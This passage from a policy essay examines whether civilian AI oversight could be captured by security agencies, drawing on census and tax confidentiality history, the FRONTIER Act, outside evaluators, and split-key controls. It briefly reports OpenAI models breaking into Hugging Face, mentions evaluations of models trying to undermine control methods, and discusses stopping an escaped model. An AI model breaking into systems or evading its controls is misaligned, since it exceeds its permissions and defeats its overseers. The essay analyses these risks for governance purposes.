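Other observers saw the same events as a reason to give the government less power. EFF, a digital-rights group, calls export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse" and sees the Pentagon's sanctions as retaliation. It points out that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. Hegseth made it easier to suspect that the June order was retaliation when he celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

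EFF also thinks restrictions on AI models raise the same First Amendment concern as the 1990s export controls on encryption software. It fought those controls and helped establish that the First Amendment protects computer code. However, it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules.

Some critics think Anthropic brought the order on itself. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argues that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* suggests that Anthropic might see the episode as a partial victory, because it set a precedent for the licensing that the company wants. But that article also calls for clear standards from Congress and civilian control, so at least some opponents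 of licensing hold views fairly close to Ball's.

Whoever is right about motives, these events are a strong argument against vague powers to block a release. A government that will stretch a trade law to stop a model would probably stretch an AI licence too. The events are much weaker evidence on whether companies should report training runs or incidents, because officials acted against Anthropic without such reports. Keeping civilian regulators weak would not have protected the company from either department.

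### A company with enemies in Washington

Anthropic was an unusual target because it was on bad terms with the White House. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", and the Pentagon's research chief called Amodei a liar. Ball adds that the company supports Democratic candidates. A company with better relations might have received a private warning and a week to fix the bypass. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, so we can't infer from the June order how officials would treat OpenAI or Google.

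Anthropic also obeyed the June order immediately, so the hard parts of a takeover were not tested. Nobody found out what the government would have done if the company had kept its models running, or whether its engineers would have worked under federal direction.

The United States also had no AI regulator with legal powers at the time, so these events can't show what difference one would have made. A regulator might have told Lutnick that the bypass was minor and a patch would be enough, or it might equally have given him extensive documentation to support his letter.

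Anthropic could afford the fight. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it had older models to sell while Fable was unavailable. Legion, one of its customers, told the court that losing access was threatening its survival. A small developer with only one model might have accepted any terms within days.

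## Do confidentiality laws keep regulators' data from security agencies?

The officials who acted against Anthropic had no compulsory reports to search, but a future government might have years of reports on training plans, failed tests and security measures. A security agency's access to them would depend on a confidentiality firewall, a legal rule that prevents data given to one agency for one purpose from being shared with another agency or used for another purpose.

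### What a firewall consists of

The US Census Act, one of the strictest American examples, has the four usual parts. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010), an opinion from the office that interprets the law for the executive branch, sets out most of them:

1. **Purpose.** The Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics.
2. **Recipients.** Only sworn staff of the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, may examine individual reports.
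3. **Penalties.** An employee who reveals an answer can go to prison for up to five years.
4. **Exceptions.** A handful of named laws allow specific transfers, such as some business data for two other statistical agencies.

The strength of a firewall usually depends on its exceptions. Heavy penalties achieve little if an official can lawfully release anything by calling it a matter of national security. A vague exception for disclosures that other laws authorize can be just as damaging. The Trade Secrets Act, for example, makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' secrets only when the disclosure is "not authorized by law", so any other statute that allows the transfer removes the protection. The Census Act has no general exception of either kind.

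Most confidentiality clauses restrict public disclosure, but far fewer restrict a regulator from sharing a company's reports with other agencies. An exemption from public-records law, for example, stops a journalist or competitor from obtaining a report, but it doesn't stop the regulator from emailing the report to the NSA.

### How Congress opened the census in 1942

Congress had protected individuals' and businesses' census answers since 1929. In 1939 the FBI proposed a law giving itself and Army and Navy intelligence access to them. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) recounts that the Census Bureau objected and President Roosevelt agreed to drop the bill. After he won re-election, his administration forced the bureau's director to retire. The new director, J. C. Capt, revived the idea within days of his confirmation. His version passed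 the Senate in August 1941 but stalled in a suspicious House committee.

The war ended the delay, and in March 1942 Congress took up Capt's suggestion to put the proposal into the Second War Powers Act. The act let the commerce secretary, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", give any record in the department's possession to any agency whose head asked for it in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". Agencies did not need a judge's approval. Three agencies made at least 31 requests in the first 96 days under the new rules. Most of the business disclosures that Anderson and Seltzer could document seem to have been for war planning and procurement, and companies generally accepted them.

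The Census Bureau also helped the government send Japanese Americans to internment camps by supplying block-by-block figures showing where they lived in California and six other states, according to Scientific American's *Confirmed*. On 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau, whose department included the Secret Service, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The bureau supplied them within seven days. The stated reason was a 17-month-old threat to the president's life, made by a man who had since gone into hospital with schizophrenia. Anderson and Seltzer couldn't establish whether the Secret Service put anyone on the list under surveillance.

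Only the list of names required lifting confidentiality for individual records. The block figures contained no names, and even today's Census Act allows tables that don't reveal a particular person's answers. Such tables would protect AI companies even less, because there are so few frontier developers. A table of planned training runs by state might be enough to identify a lab.

The researchers concluded that the bureau had broken no law, Fordham University reported, but the bureau had denied for decades that it handed over names. The bureau had no record of the disclosure, so the researchers found the proof in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. They made it public in 2007, some 64 years after the disclosure.

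Congress let the wartime provision lapse in March 1947, and the 1929 rule applied again. The rule had some effect later that year, when the Munitions Board asked for confidential data on manufacturers and officials agreed that the bureau would first have to get each company's consent.

### A promise is weaker than a statute

An official promise of secrecy is easier to break than a law. President Taft assured Americans that the 1910 census had nothing to do with "army or jury service", but the law at the time protected only businesses' answers. During the First World War, officials used individuals' answers to prosecute men who hadn't registered for the draft.

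Two disputes in the 1950s allow a better comparison, because in both, antitrust investigators wanted company reports held by a civilian agency. Oil companies voluntarily reported figures to the Bureau of Mines. The bureau's form promised to keep a company's figures confidential if it ticked a box, "except that they may be disclosed to defense agencies". In 1957, after petrol prices jumped during the Suez crisis, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked for the files to investigate price-fixing. The bureau's director warned that companies would stop reporting. His superiors in the Interior Department refused Brownell at first, then gave in that September.

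The director could rely only on an administrative promise. The Federal Reports Act of 1942 let an agency give confidential information to another agency that had the legal power to compel companies to provide it. The Justice Department argued that it qualified because it could use grand-jury subpoenas. The budget officials who oversaw federal statistics disagreed but found that they couldn't stop the transfer, and one of them wrote that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better".

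The Census Bureau refused similar requests because its own statute took precedence over the Federal Reports Act. Ed Goldfield, a senior official there, told investigators from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that they could copy the census form, put their own name on it and send it to the companies. The investigators didn't want to, because companies answered the census honestly in the belief that it couldn't hurt them, and they expected less candour if the FTC asked. Confidential AI safety reports would attract a security agency for the same reason, since a company that trusts its regulator will admit things it would never tell the Pentagon.

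The FTC then got around census confidentiality by demanding the copies of their answers that many companies had kept, as the Census Bureau had suggested. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in a case about the St. Regis Paper Company, that the law didn't protect those copies. Within a year, Congress made them immune from legal process.

Congress was much slower to protect the data held by other statistical agencies. In 1991 the Justice Department decided that the government's energy statisticians had to give company data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use. Congress did not pass a general law protecting data collected for statistics until 2002.

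### The FBI agents in Colorado Springs

On 13 August 1980, four FBI agents arrived at a census office in Colorado Springs with a search warrant. They were investigating whether staff had faked questionnaires to collect pay, and they wanted the originals. An employee tried to persuade them that the warrant didn't override the Census Act. Vincent Barabba, then the census director, recalls in *Testimony of Vincent P. Barabba* (2020) that he telephoned the head of the FBI, and their staff worked out a compromise.

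They put the questionnaires in a room with two locks. The FBI held one key and a census official held the other. Only census staff could go in, while an agent watched them from outside. Experienced census workers then interviewed the households again and reported the discrepancies to the FBI without revealing anyone's answers.

The forms stayed confidential partly because an employee knew the law and spoke up, and partly because the FBI could get what it needed without them. A compromise would have been harder to reach if the agents had wanted the people named in the forms.

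The 2010 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel dealt with a more serious threat, Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI ask a court for "any tangible things" relevant to certain terrorism and intelligence investigations. Read literally, that included census forms. The Justice Department's National Security Division thought a court order might compel the commerce secretary to hand them over, but the FBI disagreed.

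The office sided with the FBI and the Commerce Department. Section 215 didn't mention the census, and for more than sixty years the executive branch had presumed that general laws about access to information don't override the Census Act's specific protection. Congress had also amended the Census Act several times without weakening the courts' strict reading of it.

Student records were less secure. The PATRIOT Act expressly opened confidential records held by the Department of Education to certain terrorism investigations. A separate privacy law protected schools' own records, and the Cato Institute's *Census Meets Patriot Act* reports that government lawyers hesitated to seek them under section 215 until Congress named such records in an amendment. Confidentiality protections can therefore survive a broad security law that doesn't mention the protected data, but Congress can override them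 by naming the data explicitly.

Even for the census, the 2010 opinion is only the executive branch's interpretation, and a later Justice Department could withdraw it. Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality* reports on an internal email that raised doubts about the department's commitment to the opinion. The public could read the opinion only after a four-year EFF lawsuit for records. The opinion also did not settle what agencies could learn by surveillance, or from people and companies that had answered the census. A firewall around an AI regulator would likewise leave the companies' own files exposed unless the law covered them too.

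### Tax records and immigration enforcement

An AI regulator can't simply copy the census rule, because statisticians never need to act against the people who answer them. A regulator may have to fine a company or order it to fix a model. This makes it more like the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which also collects information to enforce a law.

Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax information confidential but allows some disclosures for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. Investigators need a judge's order to get most of what taxpayers file. A looser exception, section 6103(i)(2), allows the IRS to release certain other information, including an address, in response to a written request. The request must include the taxpayer's name and address, and the information may go only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case.

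In 2025 the IRS agreed to use this exception to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a law enforcement agency in the Department of Homeland Security. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people and the IRS supplied 47,289, or 3.7% of them. The IRS matched 42,695 of these by name and taxpayer number without checking the address ICE had supplied. Its system only required the address field to contain something that looked like a postcode, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS sent all the results to one ICE employee, who was almost certainly not working personally on 47,000 investigations.

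| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | District court, Washington | Stopped the IRS from sharing except in strict compliance with the law |
| 5 February 2026 | District court, Massachusetts | Barred ICE and its parent department from using the addresses |
| 24 February 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to block the agreement itself |
| 8 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the November order |
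| 7 October 2026 | First Circuit | Heard the government's appeal in the Massachusetts case |

The D.C. Circuit's two decisions are compatible. In February it held that the law allows the IRS to release addresses in response to proper requests, even if ICE wants only addresses and requests many at once. In September it held that the IRS hadn't required proper requests. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026), the judges found that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the law and warned that employees who wilfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal penalties. A district judge had found the IRS's disclosures to ICE unlawful earlier in the year, according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE ‘approximately 42,695 times’* (2026).

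The exception covers criminal cases, but ICE also enforces civil immigration law. The Massachusetts judge found that ICE wasn't "organizationally capable" of keeping the two uses apart after the transfer, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the appeal judges suggested at the October hearing that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns. They don't appear to have ruled yet.

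These orders have stopped the IRS from sharing addresses and barred ICE from using the ones it received. But the IRS had sent those addresses in the summer of 2025, months before the first order, and it would be hard to prove that nobody at ICE had used them. If the NSA received a lab's training plan in the same way, its analysts would still know what the plan said even after a court barred them from using it.

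The government also did this without changing the law. In 1942 officials needed Congress to allow access to census data, but in 2025 they used an exception that had been in the tax code for decades, on a scale its drafters may not have foreseen.

### What the AI laws protect

The AI laws and the two older statutes that US officials have used to oversee or control AI all give companies some protection from public disclosure, but none restricts sharing with other agencies as strictly as the census rule does.

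| Law | Who may receive the data | For what use | Must a court approve a transfer to another agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The European Commission, national authorities and others applying the act; some foreign regulators | Applying the act, without affecting other duties to exchange information | No |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office and attorney general, who may pass incident reports to the governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government | No firm limit after a transfer | No |
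| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No firm limit on use by other agencies | No |
| Defense Production Act | Officials acting for the president, and others if he lifts confidentiality | National defence | No |
| Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department, departments that review licences, and enforcement agencies | Licensing and enforcement | No |
| *Census Act, for comparison* | Sworn Commerce Department staff | Statistics | A court order isn't enough |
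| *Tax code, for comparison* | Tax officials and listed others | Tax, plus listed exceptions | Yes for most of what taxpayers file, but not for addresses |

Article 78 is the best of the five. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers and must delete it when they no longer need it. They must also respect trade secrets, including source code. But the article does not change existing rights and duties to exchange information, or companies' duties under national criminal law. It lists national security among the interests that confidentiality protects, which is a reason to keep a file from the public rather than from a spy agency. Elsewhere, the act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched.

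The EU's structure may protect companies more than the wording of its confidentiality rules does. The Commission's AI Office holds the main files on frontier models, and the EU treaties make the Union's archives inviolable, so a French or German intelligence service couldn't search them under its own country's law. It would have to ask the Commission for the files, or get them from a national authority that already had a copy.

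SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. When officials pass the reports on, they need only "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

New York's final text closely follows California's. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The final text sends them to a financial regulator instead. This administrative arrangement puts some distance between the reports and the security agencies, but it does not by itself prevent those agencies from obtaining them.

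The Defense Production Act, the basis of the 2024 draft rule on compute reports, bars officials from disclosing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential. Violators face up to a year in prison. The president can lift that protection by finding that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". He would almost certainly do so during a takeover, when companies would most need the protection.

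The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications from the public, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest, but it doesn't keep them from security agencies. Officials who learn something relevant to enforcement must tell the other agencies that enforce export controls, and the Defense Department can review licence applications. If Anthropic had applied for a licence in June 2026 instead of switching off its models, the Defense Department, which had blacklisted the company, could normally have reviewed the application. The act exempts census data from its sharing duty, and Congress could do the same for AI safety reports.

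### What a strong clause would need

The weaknesses of the earlier firewalls suggest what an American AI law should include:

- A rule that no other statute opens the files unless it names this one. Without that, officials can argue that a general security law or emergency order is enough.
- A closed list of recipients and uses, which also covers summaries, staff notes and the copies that companies keep.
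- A judge's approval for each transfer to a security agency. The agency should have to name the company, explain why it needs the information and show that it can't get it another way.
- A log of every request, with prompt notice to the company and to Congress. Officials could delay the notice during an investigation, but not for 64 years.
- Penalties for the official who asks as well as the one who complies, a right for companies to sue, and a duty to delete anything an agency obtained unlawfully.

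The judge should also decide whether the request fits the purpose of the exception. The tax cases depended on missing addresses and on who received the results. It was lucky that the request for 1.28 million records had these defects, since ICE might have avoided some of them with better preparation.

Strict secrecy can hinder law enforcement. In 1962 Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, complained that it reduced law enforcement to "blind man's buff, played by different departments of the same government". He had a point, since the companies protected by the secrecy might have been fixing prices. The harm could be greater with AI, because officials hunting an escaped model can't wait a week for a judge's permission. A law could let the regulator share the model's location and technical details immediately, bar any other use of them, and require a judge to review the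 transfer within days. That exception would have to be defined narrowly, because officials will be tempted to describe ordinary disputes as emergencies.

No confidentiality clause can bind a later Congress, which can repeal it or suspend it during a war. A president can also replace the officials who defend it, as Roosevelt did with the census director, or order them to break the law before the courts can rule. But if the statute is clear, he must at least either ask Congress publicly to change the law, a step that delayed the census proposal in 1941, or give an order that his staff know could send them to prison.

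Repealing a confidentiality law can also expose information that people gave while the law protected it. The 1942 act covered records "now or hereafter" in the Commerce Department's possession, including answers people gave in 1940, when the law still guaranteed their secrecy. An AI company's reports would face the same risk for as long as the regulator kept them, which is a reason to collect less.

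## Can oversight be designed so that it is hard to take over?

Confidentiality laws protect companies only while officials obey them and Congress leaves them unchanged. Another approach is to make sure the regulator never holds what a takeover would require, or can't use it without help from somebody outside the government.

### Collecting less

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed excluding small-scale computing from any compute rules. They estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million at cloud prices, so a rule with that threshold would cover only large companies. Such rules concern data-centre chips, which made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

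A high threshold misses some small models that are dangerous. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of that computing power. President Biden's 2023 order therefore set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences. A high threshold also doesn't protect the few frontier developers that a security agency would most want to control, because they still have to report.

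Regulators can often lower a threshold later, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Leicht favours, would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. Bringing in small developers would require going back to Congress, even if a small model turned out to be the real danger. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

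Regulators can also ask for summaries instead of raw data. Under the bill, large developers would normally send Commerce a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A spy who read it might learn that a company was worried about a model's hacking skills, but not which prompts brought them out. However, the regulator couldn't check the summary without seeing more. As a partial remedy, the company could keep the full test log and give the regulator only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. The fingerprint would expose later tampering but not a log that was false from the start.

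Deletion dates limit what a future government inherits. When someone passes a federal background check to buy a gun, the FBI has to destroy the buyer's identifying details within 24 hours. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers and their outside assessors to keep unredacted assessments and supporting materials for at least five years. With an assessment at least every six months, each company would have ten or more on file. There is a good reason to keep them, since after an accident investigators will want to know what the assessors had warned about. But details such as who can copy a model's weights could be deleted much sooner, because a regulator mostly needs the current ones.

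All these measures withhold information, and an agency can get around them by asking the company directly. The Defense Production Act already allows that, as the mandatory survey of January 2024 showed. Collecting less would therefore delay a determined government by only weeks.

### Records that are hard to search

American gun law lets officials look up one gun without being able to list every owner. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bars regulators from setting up a national gun register, and spending laws forbid them to centralise dealers' records. To trace a gun from a crime scene, the police send its serial number to a federal tracing centre in West Virginia, whose staff then follow the gun from hand to hand:

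1. They ask the manufacturer which wholesaler or dealer received the gun.
2. They follow the sales until they reach the shop that sold it to the public.
3. The shop looks up the buyer in its own records.

If the shop has closed, the centre usually has its records, among hundreds of millions of others. It keeps them as images that staff can't search by a buyer's name, so they have to find the right shop's files and page through them. An urgent trace takes about a day and a routine one often takes a week or more, whereas a search of a database could take seconds.

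An AI regulator could copy this design for rented computing power. After an attack, officials could trace the customer through the data centre and then the cloud company, without the government holding a list of every customer. It would do much less to protect frontier developers, because they are few and already well known.

Keeping records in a format that is slow to search also protects people less as software improves. If an AI model could read a page for a tenth of a cent, making a billion pages searchable would cost $1 million. The legal ban on centralising records therefore matters more than their format, but in 2016 congressional auditors found that the gun bureau had at times broken it.

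### Evaluators outside the government

Testers outside the government could hold much of the sensitive information instead. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. METR's staff can see more of that material and publish their conclusions.

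Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR had less freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when participating companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

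OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI, checking whether its models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception.

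Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but is glad that OpenAI did it voluntarily.

If outside evaluators do the testing, a security agency that takes over the regulator doesn't also get their information and trained staff. A president can order the Commerce Department's testers to work with the NSA, but METR's employees can refuse or resign. The drawback is that the regulator has to rely on evaluators who need the company's permission for access, and it may not have seen the evidence behind their conclusions.

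Evaluators may also go easy on their clients. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects this under a new Illinois law, because AI companies choose and pay their auditors, who will compete to be the least trouble. He thinks federal licensing and conflict-of-interest rules could prevent it. But he pointed out that under an earlier draft of the federal scheme, a company that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have had to act on the auditor's advice. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write rules on when companies must correct a problem.

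Keeping information in more places also gives thieves more targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems. A nonprofit is unlikely to guard secrets as well as the companies it evaluates.

### Could the government make evaluators talk?

Civilian AI oversight probably could become a tool for security agencies. A confidentiality agreement between METR and Anthropic doesn't override a valid subpoena, and the Defense Production Act's investigative powers cover any person, not only manufacturers. A small nonprofit like METR would also find it harder than Anthropic to pay for a long court fight.

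An agency might not get much this way, though. Since METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment, most of the documents probably stay on Anthropic's machines. The agency wouldn't get the model's weights, but it could obtain drafts, notes and the recollections of six people who might know a great deal about how the safeguards fail.

The FRONTIER Act would make it easier to compel disclosure. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors, called independent verification organisations, and give them unredacted records and access to staff. The Commerce Department and the attorney general, who oversees the FBI, could then see any unredacted assessment and its supporting materials "upon request", without a judge's approval or a stated purpose. The bill exempts these files from public-records law but doesn't forbid the Justice Department from passing them to the NSA. The attorney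 general would get only a redacted copy of a separate audit of whether companies follow their own safety plans. Congress could also limit the attorney general to redacted copies of the assessments and require a court order for anything more.

Commerce could also put pressure on the assessors, because it would license them. It must revoke a licence on grounds that include a finding that new technology has made the assessor's methods obsolete. An official could use that as an excuse to remove an assessor who kept finding a favoured company unsafe or an unpopular one safe.

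The bill would partly divide custody of the assessments and incident reports by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive them. A president would find it harder to misrepresent an assessment that an attorney general from the other party had also read. But the bill would also bar states from imposing their own new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. If courts decided that this ban covered the laws in California and New York, reports that now go to state offices would go first to the Commerce Department, which issued the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

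### An investigator that can't give orders

After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, Leicht's model for an AI investigator, can only recommend changes, and the aviation regulator decides whether to order them. A security agency that took over a similar board for AI would get its files and investigators but no power to stop a model. However, a company could also refuse to fix a flaw the board had found, even if another accident seemed likely.

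Copying the aviation law exactly could let the FBI lead many investigations meant for a civilian board. Under that law, the board must give the FBI priority if the attorney general, in consultation with the board's chair, finds that a crash may have been an intentional crime. Few plane crashes raise that suspicion, but many AI incidents would. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, they did something that would normally be a crime if a person did it, and officials could argue that someone might have directed them. An AI law could keep the board in the lead unless the attorney general had evidence of a human attacker.

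### Limits on emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident. An order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
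2. The company has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, show the company the information behind the order, and bear the burden of proof.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary can't issue another like it unless the facts have materially changed.
4. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make new findings each time.

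These rules are much tighter than those of June 2026 or the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

| | June 2026 export letter | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | One of four listed events | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Expiry date | None known | None | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| Challenge within the government | Negotiation | Request within 48 hours, answer in five days | Hearing, with a decision in 30 days |
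| Court review | Ordinary lawsuit | Appeal within 60 days | After a final order |
| Disclosure | Confidential letter | Report to Congress, no deadline | Congress told in three days; final orders published |

The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act is court review. No court could block a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A secretary could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it in court. The June order lasted only 18 days. The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it isn't clear that this would cover a claim that an order punished a company for its speech, one of the arguments Anthropic won on in California.

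The bill's most useful provision against a takeover is an exclusivity clause. No official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure, and a company could sue over an order that bypassed it. This deals with the problem of officials ignoring a new AI law and using an older one. But a future secretary could cite a different ground, such as foreign military use, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason. The clause also wouldn't cover the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which rested on the claim that Claude was a risk in military systems.

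The bill doesn't require a judge to approve an order in advance. Wiretap law offers a compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to the surveillance court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials stop a model immediately but require them to defend the order in court within a week.

### Keys that several people hold

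Commands sent to chips need a different safeguard, because a chip accepts commands from anyone who has the right key. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that any three of five holders can rebuild it. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out the key. The actual method uses modular arithmetic, so that two points reveal nothing about the key.

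Split keys already protect the internet's address system. The organisation that coordinates it needs at least three of seven trusted people to unlock the device that holds the system's master key. For AI, split keys are still mostly a proposal. Sastry and colleagues suggested giving several parties joint control over risky training runs, but described many of the mechanisms in their paper as sketches.

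Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure and a separate 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Holders needed to send a stop command | Chance that enough give in | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, no split | 10% | 10% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders is better in both respects than relying on one. But these invented numbers apply only if the holders act independently. If all five work for the same president, one order could reach them all, so at least three should be outside the executive branch.

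Splitting the key works differently if chips need a regularly renewed licence, because the chips then stop when key holders refuse to sign. If a renewal needs four of five signatures, any two holders can shut everyone down by refusing. Requiring only two signatures would make an improper shutdown harder, since four holders would have to refuse, but it would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

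Split keys withhold only technical control, so a government that couldn't get the signatures could still send the company a legal order.

### Proving compliance without showing the data

Nuclear inspectors can check a warhead without learning how it works. A device measures the warhead's radiation behind a screen, compares the result with what the treaty requires, and shows only a pass or a fail. Sastry and colleagues suggested that new technology might do the same for AI, telling a regulator only whether a computation followed the rules. An agency that took over the regulator's files would then find little except pass-or-fail results.

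Developers of nuclear inspection systems have built such barriers, but Sastry and colleagues said the AI version had yet to be shown to be feasible and secure. The AI version would also prevent the regulator from seeing anything it hadn't thought to check. A test designed to detect an oversized training run might pass a smaller one that produced a model capable of hiding its abilities. Whoever controls the device's software could also change what it checks. An agency could replace "Is this run too large?" with "Is this company training a military rival's model?", so the company would need the right to inspect and approve every update.

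### Is divided oversight too slow?

These divisions and checks slow the response to a dangerous model, which could be disastrous if the model were spreading between data centres or breaking into another company's systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor who thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has up to 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. In less urgent cases the assessor has seven days to report a new problem, the company has another seven to respond, and the assessor has seven more to judge the response.

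The objection is strong against rules that require everyone to agree before anyone can act, but weaker against rules that let officials act first and justify themselves soon afterwards. A provisional order would let the secretary stop a model the same day he learned of the danger. He might not learn of it soon enough, so an assessor should have to report an escaped model within hours.

Speed also helps an official who wants to abuse the power, as Truman's seizure of the steel mills within hours shows. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by setting stricter rules for seizing a model than for halting it. If officials halt a model by mistake, the company loses money but can switch the model back on. If they copy the weights, a court can't easily undo it. An emergency may justify a halt before a judge reviews the case, but it will seldom require officials to take the weights or run the model themselves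 within hours. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers only suspensions and restrictions. A stronger version would also forbid officials to copy weights or direct a company's staff without a court's approval.
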